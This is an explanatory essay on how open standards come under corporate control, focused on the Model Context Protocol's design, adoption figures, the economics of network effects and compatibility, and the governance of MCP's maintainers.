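# How open standards come under the control of companies and foundations, and what this does to interoperability between AI applications

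## What an open standard is, and how one can be captured or enclosed

An open standard is a public technical specification that anyone may implement on terms open to all. Examples include the Internet Protocol, which carries data between networks, and HTML, the language of web pages. Companies that have never dealt with one another can follow the same standard and make products that work together without custom integration for each pair. Engineers call this interoperability.

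Since late 2024, companies have been publishing open standards for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model uses other software to carry out tasks. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), released by the AI company Anthropic in November 2024. It now connects assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to outside tools and data. Anyone may read MCP's specification and build on it, but far fewer people can change it. A developer who follows it fully may still need a company's permission to reach that company's users or data. Similar limits have applied to public standards throughout the history of computing.

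### Protocols, standards and their makers

A protocol is a set of rules for the format and order of messages between programs. An interoperability standard is somewhat broader. *A Tale of Two Layers* (Contreras, 2017) describes it as a set of protocols and design parameters that lets products from different vendors work together with little effort from the user. In practice the two terms overlap. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) observes that protocols often become standards simply because enough people adopt them. A specification that becomes a standard through market adoption, without the approval of a formal body, is a de facto standard. Contreras gives Adobe's PDF document format as an example.

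The word "open" is harder to define, mostly because of patents. A specification can be free to read while a patent covers a technique that every conforming product has to use. Most standards organisations therefore require participants to disclose such patents, license them, or both. The licence may be free, or it may carry a royalty that must be "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory". *How Many Standards in a Laptop?* (Biddle, Woods and White, 2010) identified 251 interoperability standards in a single laptop and examined the patent terms of 197 of them. About 75% came with reasonable-royalty terms, 22% were royalty-free, and 3% relied on a patent pool, in which owners license their patents together. Most of the standards examined would therefore not count as open under a definition that rules out royalties.

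In *No Standard for Standards* (2017), Biddle, a lawyer who has studied standards organisations for years, sorts the sources of standards into three kinds. Formal standards bodies have some direct or indirect authority from governments; the engineering association IEEE, for instance, produced the 802.11 standards for wireless networks. Consortia are private groups of companies without such authority, like the Bluetooth SIG. A single promoter is one company that offers its own specification to everyone else, as Adobe did with PDF. In the laptop study, consortia accounted for 44% of the standards, formal bodies for 36% and single companies for 20%, so it is not unusual for a standard to come from a single company.

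Organisations of the same type can differ in how open they are. Biddle's *Linux Foundation is Eating the World* describes three groups in the USB consortium. A small group of "promoter" companies develops the main specifications, a larger group of "contributors" supplies technical input but had no final say in the original arrangement, and "adopters" only build the products. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which looks after most of the internet's core protocols, also counts as a consortium, but it has no membership and anyone interested can take part.

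Standards also move from one category to another. Bucknall and colleagues class early MCP as a single-promoter standard, and they class the foundation that now hosts it, which has paying corporate members, as a consortium.

### How a request travels through MCP

MCP reduces the work of connecting AI applications to tools. If every application needs its own connector to every tool, 10 applications and 100 tools may require 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements its side once, for a total of 10 + 100 = 110 implementations.

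The official overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes an exchange as involving a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is a program that offers tools or data, and it may run on the user's machine or on a company's computers over the internet. The client is a component inside the host that uses the protocol to communicate with a server, and the host creates a separate client for each one. Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a general text format that programs use to request actions from each other.

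The Model Context Protocol's official specification page, *Tools* (2026), uses the example of someone asking for the weather in New York. The client sends the server a `tools/list` message, and the server replies with an entry for each tool. In this case there is one entry, with the name `get_weather`, a short description in plain English, and a schema, which lists the tool's inputs in machine-readable form. The only input here is a location. The host combines the entries from all its servers and passes them to the language model.

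The model matches the user's question to the description and selects `get_weather`, with "New York" as the location. The model does not run the tool itself, so the host intercepts its selection and routes it to the right client, which sends a second message, `tools/call`, with the tool's name and the location. The server looks up the weather and returns a line or two of text, such as "72°F, partly cloudy". The host adds this text to the conversation, and the model uses it to write its answer. The specification recommends, but does not require, that applications always let a person refuse a tool call.

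MCP leaves two sets of decisions in this exchange to the host's maker and the server's owner. The host's maker decides how the application uses its model and what it does with the information servers supply, and so has wide discretion over which tools the model can consider. The server's owner decides what to offer and to whom. The Model Context Protocol specification explicitly allows the list of tools to vary with the authorisation the caller presents, and an empty list is a valid reply, so two applications can send the same correct message to the same server and get back different tools.

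A second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, covers communication between agents. An A2A agent publishes a description of what it can do and how to reach it, so that agents from other makers can find it and delegate tasks to it.

### How MCP spread

OpenAI, Anthropic's direct competitor, began to support MCP across its products in March 2025, four months after the protocol's release. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The AAIF is a fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the Linux operating system and many other shared software projects.

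On the day of the transfer, the Model Context Protocol project reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code programmers use to build clients and servers. By late July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) put the number at close to half a billion, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, put it above 400 million. The newest count, from a tracker in *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) that uses data from the package registries, is about 656 million downloads of the Python and TypeScript kits in the 30 days to mid-November 2026. The official MCP registry, a public list of servers, had 64,935 entries on 15 November, up from somewhat under 2,000 a year earlier.

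These figures are better evidence of growth than of size. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so download counts don't measure the number of users, and a listed server may have no users at all. Server counts also vary with the method. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study that found over 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, more than the official registry listed nine months later. The trend for a single kit is harder to dismiss because the method stayed the same throughout. Monthly downloads of the TypeScript version rose from 35 million in November 2025 to 296 million in October 2026.

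### Capture and enclosure

A nominally open standard is captured when one firm or a small group effectively decides how it develops. *Safeguarding the Standard* (Lindsay, 2012) applies the term to standards organisations, which need cooperation from firms with divergent interests and which a single firm, or several acting together, can come to dominate. A standard can also be captured from the start, as MCP was, because Anthropic alone developed and promoted it at first. Capture in this sense need not involve abuse, and a captured standard may be well made and easy to use.

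Enclosure means making practical use of an open standard depend on something privately controlled, such as a directory, an account or a store of data. The word comes from England, where landowners fenced off common land and made it private property between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries. Boyle (2003), in *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain*, argued that something similar was happening to ideas, as new or extended intellectual property rights covered things that people had regarded as common property, or as impossible to sell. Boyle called this "the enclosure of the intangible commons of the mind".

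The comparison needs some adjustment to fit a protocol, because Boyle was writing about property rights that the state creates. The text of an open protocol usually stays as free as it was, but an owner restricts access to something next to it, such as the list in which users look for servers or the records that a server draws on. The owner does this with contracts, passwords and product design, often without any new legal right. Developers can therefore still use the protocol, unlike the English villagers who lost the field itself, but they may have nobody to use it with.

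Patents involve both the older meaning and the newer one. Contreras recounts a case that the computer maker Dell settled with the US Federal Trade Commission in 1996. A Dell engineer had certified that the company held no patents essential to a standard for a video bus, a channel that carries data to a computer's display hardware. Dell then tried to enforce patents against firms that had implemented the standard. The Commission accused Dell of unfair competition, and the company agreed not to enforce its patent against anyone who implemented the standard. The dispute was about who could use the standard, not how it was drafted.

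Patent hold-up is the demand for excessive royalties after manufacturers have committed to a standard. It is better classed as enclosure than as capture, where Lindsay would put it, because the patent owner can charge for use of the standard but gains no say over its next version. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Fairer voting rules can weaken one firm's control over a specification but not over a directory it runs, and an order to open the directory would not change who controls the drafting.

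### Text, process and use

The text of a specification, the process for changing it, and whatever a person needs in order to use it can each be open while the others are closed, so it helps to consider them separately. Many adopters receive USB's specifications, for example, but a few promoter companies control the drafting, and a manufacturer must go through a certification and licensing programme to put the logo on a product.

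MCP's text is open, since the specification and official SDKs are public and anyone may build on them. Its process is partly open, since anyone can propose changes but two Lead Maintainers have final authority over decisions. Its use is also partly open. A developer can write and run a server without permission, but needs credentials to reach another company's data and depends on the makers of AI applications to reach their users.

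A change in the process can alter the terms of using a standard even while its text stays public. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a small example. In it, the maintainers deprecated "sampling", a feature that let a server use the language model of whatever host it was connected to, so that the server's developer did not have to choose a model supplier. Until then, MCP had recommended no alternative to sampling. The feature will keep working for at least twelve months, but the MCP overview now directs developers of new servers to connect to a model provider's own interface, which usually means opening an account with one. Few developers had used sampling, and nothing suggests that the maintainers meant to favour model providers. Still, developers who want to stay independent of any particular model company had a standard way to do so and will now have to find another.

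## Why markets settle on one protocol, and when a dominant firm gains from incompatibility

A shared protocol saves more work the more products use it. With 10 AI applications and 100 tools, 110 implementations of one protocol replace 1,000 custom connectors. An eleventh application would need only one more implementation with the protocol, but another 100 connectors without it. The saving is smaller in small systems. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) gives an example with 3 applications and 3 tools, where 6 implementations replace 9 connectors. With 2 of each, both approaches would need 4.

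This arithmetic explains why companies want a shared protocol, but not why they so often end up with only one. If the 10 applications split between two rival protocols and all 100 tools support both, that takes 10 + 200 = 210 implementations. This is nearly twice as many as with one protocol, but still only about a fifth of the 1,000 needed without a shared protocol, so having two would be workable. Markets settle on one mostly because each user's choice changes the value of a protocol to everyone else.

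### Network effects and tipping

A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. Telephones have direct effects because each new subscriber is one more person to call, while personal computers have indirect effects because a popular machine attracts more software. MCP's network effects are mostly indirect. A Claude user gains nothing directly when someone else connects ChatGPT to an MCP server, but a larger audience gives companies more reason to build servers, which Claude can also use.

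In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers must guess how large each network will be before they buy. A buyer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is the value of the product on its own and v(y) is the extra value of a network with expected size y. This extra value grows with the size of the network, but each added user contributes less than the one before. Firms then choose how much to sell, and the result is an equilibrium only if the buyers guessed right.

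In a made-up example, expectations alone determine whether two firms share a market or one takes all of it. The firms sell incompatible products that are otherwise identical and cost nothing to make. The keenest buyer would pay 10 for either product without a network, and each unit that the two firms sell lowers the price by 1. A network of 7 adds 11 to what people will pay, and a network of 11 adds 12. If everyone expects each firm to sell 7, each can charge 10 + 11 − 14 = 7, and neither can earn more by selling a different amount. If everyone expects the first firm to sell 11 and the second to sell nothing, the first can charge 10 + 12 − 11 = 11, and it sells 11 as expected. The second stays out of the market because, with no network to offer, it could charge at most 10 − 11 = −1. Economists say that a market has tipped when expectations and purchases reinforce each other until one network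 has nearly all the users.

Suppose the two firms now make their products compatible, so that all buyers belong to one network, and that a network of 15 adds 12.5. Each firm sells 7.5 at a price of 7.5. Profit falls from 121 to about 56 for the firm that had the whole market, and rises from zero to about 56 for its rival. The buyers' combined surplus (what they were willing to pay, minus what they paid) rises from 60.5 to 112.5. Compatibility is better overall, but the dominant firm would block it if it could. Katz and Shapiro find the same pattern more generally: firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even where it would raise total welfare, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even where it costs more than it is worth.

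Expectations probably mattered for MCP in early 2025, when it was still one company's proposal. A developer deciding whether to write a server had to guess which assistants would support the protocol a year later. Once OpenAI decided to adopt it, developers could expect a server written for Anthropic's products to also reach the users of Anthropic's main competitor.

A standard's existing users help keep it in place. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) study markets where users can only move to a new standard gradually. Whoever moves first is incompatible with nearly everyone for a while and bears more than a fair share of the burden of the change, so a better technology can fail because nobody wants to go first. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". Conversely, new users may rush to a new standard without considering the people they leave behind on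 the old one, which produces "excess momentum". In such markets, a temporary price cut can keep a competitor out permanently, and announcing a product before it exists can decide which standard wins. Whether these tactics help or harm users overall depends on the case.

### When a worse connection pays

A company with a large network can also give competitors a poor connection to it. Suppose a user of network i gets a benefit of b(n_i + q·n_j), where n_i is the number of people on the user's own network, n_j is the number on the other, and b is the value of being able to reach one person. The quality of the connection between the networks, q, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). With 70 users on one network and 30 on the other, the benefits are as follows.

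| Quality of connection (q) | Each user of the larger network | Each user of the smaller network | Lead of the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100b | 100b | 0 |
| 0.5 | 85b | 65b | 20b |
| 0 | 70b | 30b | 40b |

The larger network's lead in value per user is 40b(1 − q). Cutting q from 1 to 0.5 makes the larger firm's product worth 15b less to each user and its competitor's worth 35b less, which gives the larger firm a lead of 20b. If there were no new customers to win, the cut would only annoy the firm's existing ones. The firm gains when the lead attracts enough new business to make up for the 15b that each of its users loses.

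*Connectivity in the Commercial Internet* (Crémer, Rey and Tirole, 1999) gives a fuller model of this choice for internet backbones, the long-distance networks that carry traffic between internet providers. It extends Katz and Shapiro's model to firms that already have customers under contract and compete for new ones. Both firms must work on a connection, so the less willing one sets its quality. Both gain from a better connection because it draws more new customers into the market, but the larger firm also has a reason to prefer a worse one, which makes its network look better by comparison. When connecting is free, the larger firm chooses either a perfect connection or none, depending on how far ahead it is.

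Putting numbers into their formulas shows roughly how large a network must be to gain from cutting its connection to a competitor. Suppose the pool of possible new customers is as large as the two networks' existing customers combined. The keenest new customer values a subscription at 1 before any network benefit, access to a group the size of the whole pool adds 0.25, and each new customer costs 0.5 to serve. With a perfect connection, each network signs up a third of the pool. If a network with 70% of existing customers cuts the connection, it signs up 35% of the pool and its competitor 15%, while half the pool joins neither. The larger firm gains a little and everyone else loses a good deal. A network with 60% of existing customers would sign up only 30% of the pool after cutting the connection, so it would do better to keep it. The break-even share is two-thirds. It would rise to about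 71% if the pool were twice as large as the existing base, because a firm in a fast-growing market gives up more new business when it makes the service worse.

The result also depends on the number of competitors. Crémer and colleagues find that when there are four equal backbones, none has a reason to worsen a connection. A firm that did so would suffer as much as the competitor it cut off, and both would fall behind the two that stayed fully connected. If two of the four merge, the new firm has half of the existing customers. Cutting off both remaining competitors is still unprofitable, but cutting off one can be profitable. That competitor can then reach only half of the existing customers, while the merged firm can reach three-quarters. The third backbone could otherwise relay the cut-off competitor's traffic, so the merged firm keeps its connection to that backbone too narrow to carry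 the extra load.

In the model, joining both networks, as some internet providers did, gives customers only weak protection. When customers already belong to both, the larger firm loses less of their business by cutting the connection, because they can still reach everyone. Customers who want to join a second network afterwards have to pay for it, and access to the larger one is expensive because so many people can be reached only there.

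Regulators had faced the question in 1998, when WorldCom and MCI, which each owned one of the four largest backbones, proposed to merge. The European Commission estimated their combined share of backbone revenue at 45 to 55%. The US Department of Justice and the Commission allowed the merger only after the companies divested about half of their internet assets. Crémer and colleagues had advised GTE, which owned a competing backbone, on the merger, though they present the views in the paper as their own.

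Later work set stricter conditions for a dominant firm to gain from incompatibility. Malueg and Schwartz (2006), in *Compatibility Incentives of a Large Network Facing Multiple Rivals*, consider a large firm whose smaller competitors stay compatible with one another. The competitors then form one network, and because they also compete within it, they pursue customers more aggressively than a single firm would. The market can tip away from the largest firm, whatever its share. A working-paper version, *Interconnection Incentives of a Large Network Facing Multiple Rivals*, reports that a share above one half is necessary but not sufficient for degrading compatibility to be profitable, and that it is less likely to be profitable when the market has more room to grow.

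For now, the market for AI assistants looks more like the one with four equal backbones than the one with a merged giant. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all have assistants that connect to MCP servers, and a company that made its assistant work badly with them would lose tools that its competitors kept. The comparison is loose, since people use assistants to reach services rather than one another. Still, judging by the models, a company would have much less to lose by supporting the shared protocol poorly if its assistant had well over half of all users and the market had stopped growing quickly.

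### OSI and TCP/IP

In the 1980s two sets of networking standards competed to connect the world's computers, and the one with more official support lost. Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) was a planned family of standards for everything from cables to email. Its competitor, TCP/IP, is the pair of protocols that now carries internet traffic. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) traces OSI to a proposal that British computer companies made in 1977 to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). IBM and other large manufacturers later invested in it, and governments in Europe, North America and Asia supported it. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government outside the United States opposed adopting the internet, which they saw as non-standard American technology. Even the US government, which had funded TCP/IP, ordered its agencies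 in 1988 to buy only OSI-compliant computers after August 1990.

ISO's rules let any interested party take part in the design, and Russell argues that this openness was a major reason the project failed. Hundreds of engineers attended the meetings, and each standard had to go through four stages of drafting. Delegates argued over whether a text should read "you will comply" or "you should comply". The computer engineers wanted to send each packet of data independently, while the telephone companies wanted "virtual circuits" that imitated a phone call. The committees included both as options, which made OSI larger and harder to build. The reference model, a framework for the detailed standards still to come, became an international standard in 1984, seven years after the British proposal.

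A much smaller group of contractors developed TCP/IP for ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. ARPA and the Defense Communications Agency paid researchers to build the protocols into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, so contractors had to switch to TCP/IP to stay connected. The internet's engineers also expected working software with a proposal, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, whereas the OSI committees tried to finish the specifications first. By the early 1990s many of those committees organised their work by email that ran over TCP/IP.

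OSI's own supporters could see that it was losing ground. In 1989 one of them, Brian Carpenter, gave a conference talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation.

Accounts differ on how much the committees were to blame. In *OSI*, a reply to Russell's article posted to an internet history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) accepts the article's account as largely accurate but thinks it dwells too much on the standards process. Chiappa calls TCP/IP's head start in users "really a Big Deal", because a communication network is more useful when more people are on it. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) gives more of the credit to companies such as Cisco and 3Com, which sold equipment to large organisations that needed to connect their networks immediately. These explanations are hard to separate, because the slow standards process was one reason OSI had so few users and so little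 equipment to offer them.

Public money paid for TCP/IP, and its sponsor created many of its early users by cutting off the alternative, so its success over OSI doesn't show that the market simply chose the better product over the government's choice. TCP/IP already had users when OSI still depended on promises of future purchases, and the US purchasing rule took effect too late to help OSI much.

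### Shopping protocols that may not have tipped

AI agents that buy things for people are a newer case, and several companies have published protocols for parts of the buying process. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It covers product information, carts, checkout and order status, along with a way to pass payment credentials to the merchant. Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with Shopify and several large retailers. This protocol also lets an assistant start and complete a purchase.

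These two overlap enough to compete. Google's earlier Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from September 2025, mostly does not compete with them, because it deals with proof that the customer approved a payment. It uses separate signed digital records, called mandates, to record what the user asked for, record the contents of the cart, and authorise the payment. AP2 accepts cards, bank transfers and stablecoins, and Google designed it to work alongside MCP and A2A instead of defining the whole checkout. In China, Alibaba's Qwen assistant uses a fourth protocol, the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol from the payments company Alipay. All four began at companies rather than at a formal standards body.

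A merchant therefore doesn't have to choose between AP2 and a checkout protocol, but to sell through assistants that use different checkout protocols, it has to support each one or pay someone else to do it. Software suppliers have begun to sell that service. In January 2026 the e-commerce company commercetools launched AgenticLift, which connects a shop's existing system to ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. If 200 shops each had to support two checkout protocols, they would need 400 implementations instead of 200. When a few suppliers each write the code once and sell it to many shops, they remove most of that extra work and much of the pressure to settle on one protocol.

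That makes it plausible that several shopping protocols will last, at least for a while. Adobe counted 393% more visits from AI services to US retail sites in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Under the interconnection models, such fast market growth gives a large firm a reason to stay compatible, since it has more new business to lose. Protocols can also converge, as when IBM's protocol for communication between agents merged into Google's A2A. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* reported that rival AI companies were working together on protocols so that their agents could communicate. The models predict such cooperation among firms of similar size, but it could produce a common layer for agents and still leave merchants with more than one checkout protocol.

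### The case for a sponsor

A company that controls a standard may be the reason the standard exists. The first users of a protocol get little from it because there is hardly anyone to connect to. Somebody still has to write the software and persuade them to join. *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) models sponsors as companies that own a technology and will accept losses to promote it because they expect to profit once it has won. Nobody has the same reason to pay for promoting an unsponsored standard. But a sponsored technology can win even when a competing one is better.

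MCP's history supports the argument about speed. Bucknall and colleagues note that MCP reached about 70,000 servers in 15 months, while the internet took roughly two decades to connect a similar number of computers. Writing a small server program in 2025 was far easier than connecting a computer to a network in 1975, so Anthropic's sponsorship can explain only part of the difference. OSI is a closer comparison, because both began as written specifications that companies had to be persuaded to adopt. Agreeing on OSI's reference model took seven years, while Anthropic's main competitor supported MCP within four months.

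*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee, in which companies negotiate before committing to a standard, with market leadership, in which one company commits and hopes the others follow. Market leadership can fail because two companies may commit to different standards at the same time. In the paper's model, the committee is slower but more likely to reach agreement, and it gives better results even when the delay is taken into account. A mixture, in which the companies negotiate but any of them may go ahead alone, does better still because the threat that one will do so makes the talks more productive.

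OSI had a version of this mixture. ARPA went ahead while the committees were still talking, and the committees didn't adapt quickly enough. With MCP, Anthropic committed itself before the formal negotiations, which its competitors joined only after the protocol had spread. The competitors got a working standard early, but by the time they joined the negotiations, Anthropic had made the basic design choices and many developers had built on them. The two sponsors also had different interests. ARPA wanted its contractors' computers to communicate and had no network service to sell to the public, whereas Anthropic sells an assistant that competes with other companies' assistants that use its protocol.

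## Who decides what the MCP specification says

Eight people decide what goes into MCP's specification, and four of them work for Anthropic. Anyone can suggest a change, but these eight vote on it, and either of the two Lead Maintainers among them can veto the result. This arrangement stayed in place when Anthropic transferred the protocol to a foundation, the AAIF. The project explained in its announcement that the AAIF's board would handle budgets and membership, while each project kept full control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

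The Model Context Protocol governance page names the eight, and announcements and conference pages from 2026 give their employers.

| Maintainer | Role | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Peter Alexander | Core Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Paul Carleton | Core Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Nick Cooper | Core Maintainer | OpenAI |
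| Clare Liguori | Core Maintainer | Amazon Web Services |
| Caitie McCaffrey | Core Maintainer | Microsoft |
| Kurtis Van Gent | Core Maintainer | Google |

Both Lead Maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. AI Engineer's *David Soria Parra* lists Soria Parra on Anthropic's technical staff, and a Model Context Protocol announcement lists Delimarsky there too and Liguori at Amazon. The other affiliations come from Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026), the programme of AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026) and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026). All five employers sell access to language models. None of the eight maintainers works for a university, a public body or a company that only builds MCP servers.

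### How a proposal becomes part of the specification

A significant change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) starts as a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a design document that describes the change and the reasons for it. The protocol's index lists 46 SEPs, of which 45 are final and one is accepted but unfinished. The index leaves out rejected proposals, so it can't show how often the maintainers reject one.

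Sampling, the feature that let a server use the host's language model, was deprecated this way. Participants at a meeting of core contributors had suggested dropping it and two other little-used features. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, formally proposed this on 14 April. Van Gent argued that sampling was hard to implement properly, because an application had to ask a person for approval, choose a model and guard against misuse, and that few applications had done so. Sampling also gave a malicious server a way to send instructions to the user's model. Van Gent considered turning the three features into optional extensions, but existing SDKs would have needed complicated and error-prone changes. Removing the features at once would have disrupted the people who still used them.

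Each proposal needs a sponsor, who guides it through review and brings it to the Core Maintainers. Under the Model Context Protocol rules at the time, the sponsor decided when a proposal was ready for one of the Core Maintainers' fortnightly meetings. Van Gent was both author and sponsor of this proposal. The Core Maintainers accepted it, and the deprecation took effect with the July release, 15 weeks after the proposal.

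Either Lead Maintainer could have stopped it alone, and the rules provide no way to override a veto. Under those rules, Lead Maintainers are expected to explain their reasoning publicly. The Model Context Protocol contributor ladder, which sets out the project's roles, also limits their intervention to contested governance decisions and cases where the Core Maintainers can't agree.

The published proposal gives no vote count and mentions no objections, possibly because nobody objected. The reasons for it are sound enough. But it advised server developers to connect directly to model providers, and every voter's employer sells that service. Developers who relied on sampling had no vote.

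The maintainers have since changed the rules on sponsorship. Under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, an outsider must persuade a working group, a team responsible for one area of the protocol, to sponsor the idea. Maintainers close a proposal as dormant if it has no sponsor after 180 days, though the author can revive it by finding one. The Core Maintainers then consider whether a sponsored proposal has a working prototype, a clear benefit and community support, and whether it fits the project's roadmap and design principles. They can accept it, reject it or send it back. After acceptance, the author writes the specification text and completes a working implementation. If the change affects how products behave, someone must also supply a conformance test, which checks that an implementation follows the new rules.

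Core Maintainers can also sponsor a proposal as a group without a working group's approval, though under the guidelines this is meant mainly for their own ideas. A Core Maintainer whose colleagues agreed could therefore still take Van Gent's route. The process has become more demanding for everyone else. In 2025 the Model Context Protocol project invited anyone to start a proposal by posting an issue on GitHub. Now an author who isn't yet a recognised member of the project has to ask a sponsor or a working group's leader to file the proposal. Proposals outside the priorities of the roadmap, which the Core Maintainers oversee, also wait longer and have to meet a higher standard. The new sponsorship rule applies to proposals that were already open when the project adopted it.

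Some of this extra procedure helps outsiders. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) announced two releases a year, in March and September. The maintainers will freeze the list of changes two and a half months before each release. In the last month before a release, only fixes for critical security problems and serious defects can change the text, after a vote of all the Core Maintainers. A small company that maintains its own MCP software can now plan for changes without following every discussion. A proposal that misses the freeze will usually wait six months.

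Maintainers can also agree on the direction of an important change before anyone writes a proposal. The Model Context Protocol policy on retiring old features began at a maintainers' meeting in New York in March 2026, where large implementers complained that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt". The Core Maintainers agreed on the direction on 1 April, and the written proposal followed on 17 April. Anyone could comment on the proposal, but companies with people at the meeting had already helped set its purpose.

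A dispute over security that same month was more open. Many MCP servers run on the user's computer, and the host starts them with a command stored in a configuration file. The security company OX Security reported that the official SDKs passed this command to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who could change the file could run any program. One proposed remedy would have allowed clients to launch only verified servers. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic replied that MCP had no vulnerability, because the protocol treats the configuration as trusted and leaves safeguards to the host's maker. An update to MCP's security policy then clarified that position.

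Anthropic had a practical reason to refuse, since the remedy would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published a conforming description of it. Still, the refusal left other companies to protect their own users, and it was Anthropic that answered, four months after it had transferred MCP to a foundation.

### Appointment, removal and amendment

The contributor ladder has five main levels. A regular contributor can become a Member after two or three months and a Maintainer, responsible for one part of the project, after six more. Becoming a Core Maintainer normally takes another six months and an invitation, so the shortest ordinary route takes about 14 months. Core Maintainers can nominate someone by majority vote, subject to the Lead Maintainers' approval. The Lead Maintainers can also appoint Core Maintainers directly, and can remove them. The project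 deliberately keeps the number of Core Maintainers small, and they have no term limits.

Lead Maintainers serve for life, and nobody can work their way up to the role. If one leaves, those who remain choose the successor. If none remain, the Core Maintainers choose one by majority vote within 30 days. Justin Spahr-Summers, who invented MCP with Soria Parra, has given up the role. Under these rules, the choice of Delimarsky as the second Lead Maintainer would have been Soria Parra's alone.

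The other maintainers have no clear way to remove a Lead Maintainer whose decisions they oppose. They can declare a Lead Maintainer unable to continue, but that procedure is for someone who can't give notice. A general clause lets the project revoke a role for misconduct or prolonged inactivity, but it doesn't specify who would apply it to a Lead Maintainer.

Soria Parra drafted the rules for changing this structure on 5 December 2025, four days before the announcement that MCP would join the AAIF. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) allowed only Lead Maintainers to propose amendments, to prevent constant changes to the governance. It rejected elections for choosing a successor as "potentially disruptive and slow". It also rejected a 30-day comment period in favour of a minimum of five days, on the grounds that five days would cover at least one meeting cycle.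 However, the Core Maintainers meet every two weeks, so five days could pass without a meeting.

Bucknall and colleagues overstate the Lead Maintainers' power when they write that, because of these rules, only two people can make any decision to increase accountability. Two-thirds of all Core Maintainers must approve an amendment in a recorded vote, and LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that is MCP's legal home, must also approve it. There are eight Core Maintainers, including the Lead Maintainers, so an amendment needs six votes. The four who work at Anthropic would need at least two votes from people at other companies.

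The vote is a weaker check than it seems, however, because the Lead Maintainers can appoint more voters. With four new supporters, they would have eight of 12 votes, exactly two-thirds, and only LF Projects could then stop them. Nothing suggests that anyone has considered this. The restriction on who may propose an amendment matters more in practice. Even if all six other maintainers wanted elections or a term limit, they couldn't put either to a vote.

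### Whether individual seats prevent capture

The project guards against capture by giving companies no seats. *Model Context Protocol Governance* (Soria Parra, July 2025) proposed that membership belong to individuals, to "prevent capture by any single organization" and put the protocol's integrity ahead of corporate interests. People would keep their positions when they changed jobs.

This rule offers some protection. Google can't replace Van Gent with a more obedient employee, and no company can buy a vote. But maintainers' employers still pay their salaries and may decide how much time they spend on MCP. A company can also gain influence by hiring people who already have it. Anthropic employs both Lead Maintainers and half of the whole group, so it holds the strongest position despite the rule.

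MCP's rules include some checks based on employer at lower levels. A new Member needs either two sponsors from different organisations or one sponsor who is a senior maintainer. A Core Maintainer who takes on a dispute from inside a working group must not share an employer with either side. The rules set no similar limit for the eight people at the top.

The IETF, the internet standards body, also treats participants as individuals, but it chooses its leaders very differently. A nominating committee of ten people appoints members of its main boards, mostly for two-year terms. The IETF draws this committee at random from volunteers who have taken part recently, for example by attending three of the last five IETF meetings, and no more than two of the ten can have the same employer. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition, the IETF forms a recall committee by the same random method, and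 three-quarters of that committee can remove a leader.

Even so, critics accuse the IETF of corporate capture. Technology companies pay some people to work on its standards full time, and contributors from a handful of companies proposed many of the key protocols. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis by Khare and colleagues (2022), in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts for IETF documents from 2010 to 2019. Other critics describe a confrontational culture that keeps non-profit groups out. The authorship figures count individuals rather than employers, so they don't establish that companies control the standards. They do suggest that the IETF's random draw has a limited effect, because it spreads the power to choose leaders but leaves the writing to people with the time and experience to do it.

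A similar count for MCP would help show how far Anthropic dominates the actual work, but the available totals don't break contributions down by employer. The Agentic AI Foundation reports 17,327 contributors from 3,688 organisations. Someone who corrected one typo may count as much in these totals as someone who designed a major feature. The foundation also dates the first contribution to July 2019, more than five years before MCP's release, so the data evidently include some older code.

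Authorship of individual proposals only partly shows who decides what the specification says. Van Gent of Google wrote the sampling proposal and the new release rules, and McCaffrey of Microsoft helped redesign MCP's support for long-running tasks. Alexander of Anthropic wrote the framework for extensions, and Soria Parra wrote both governance documents discussed above. Anthropic's competitors therefore do some of the important design work, but the rules about who has authority came from Anthropic's side.

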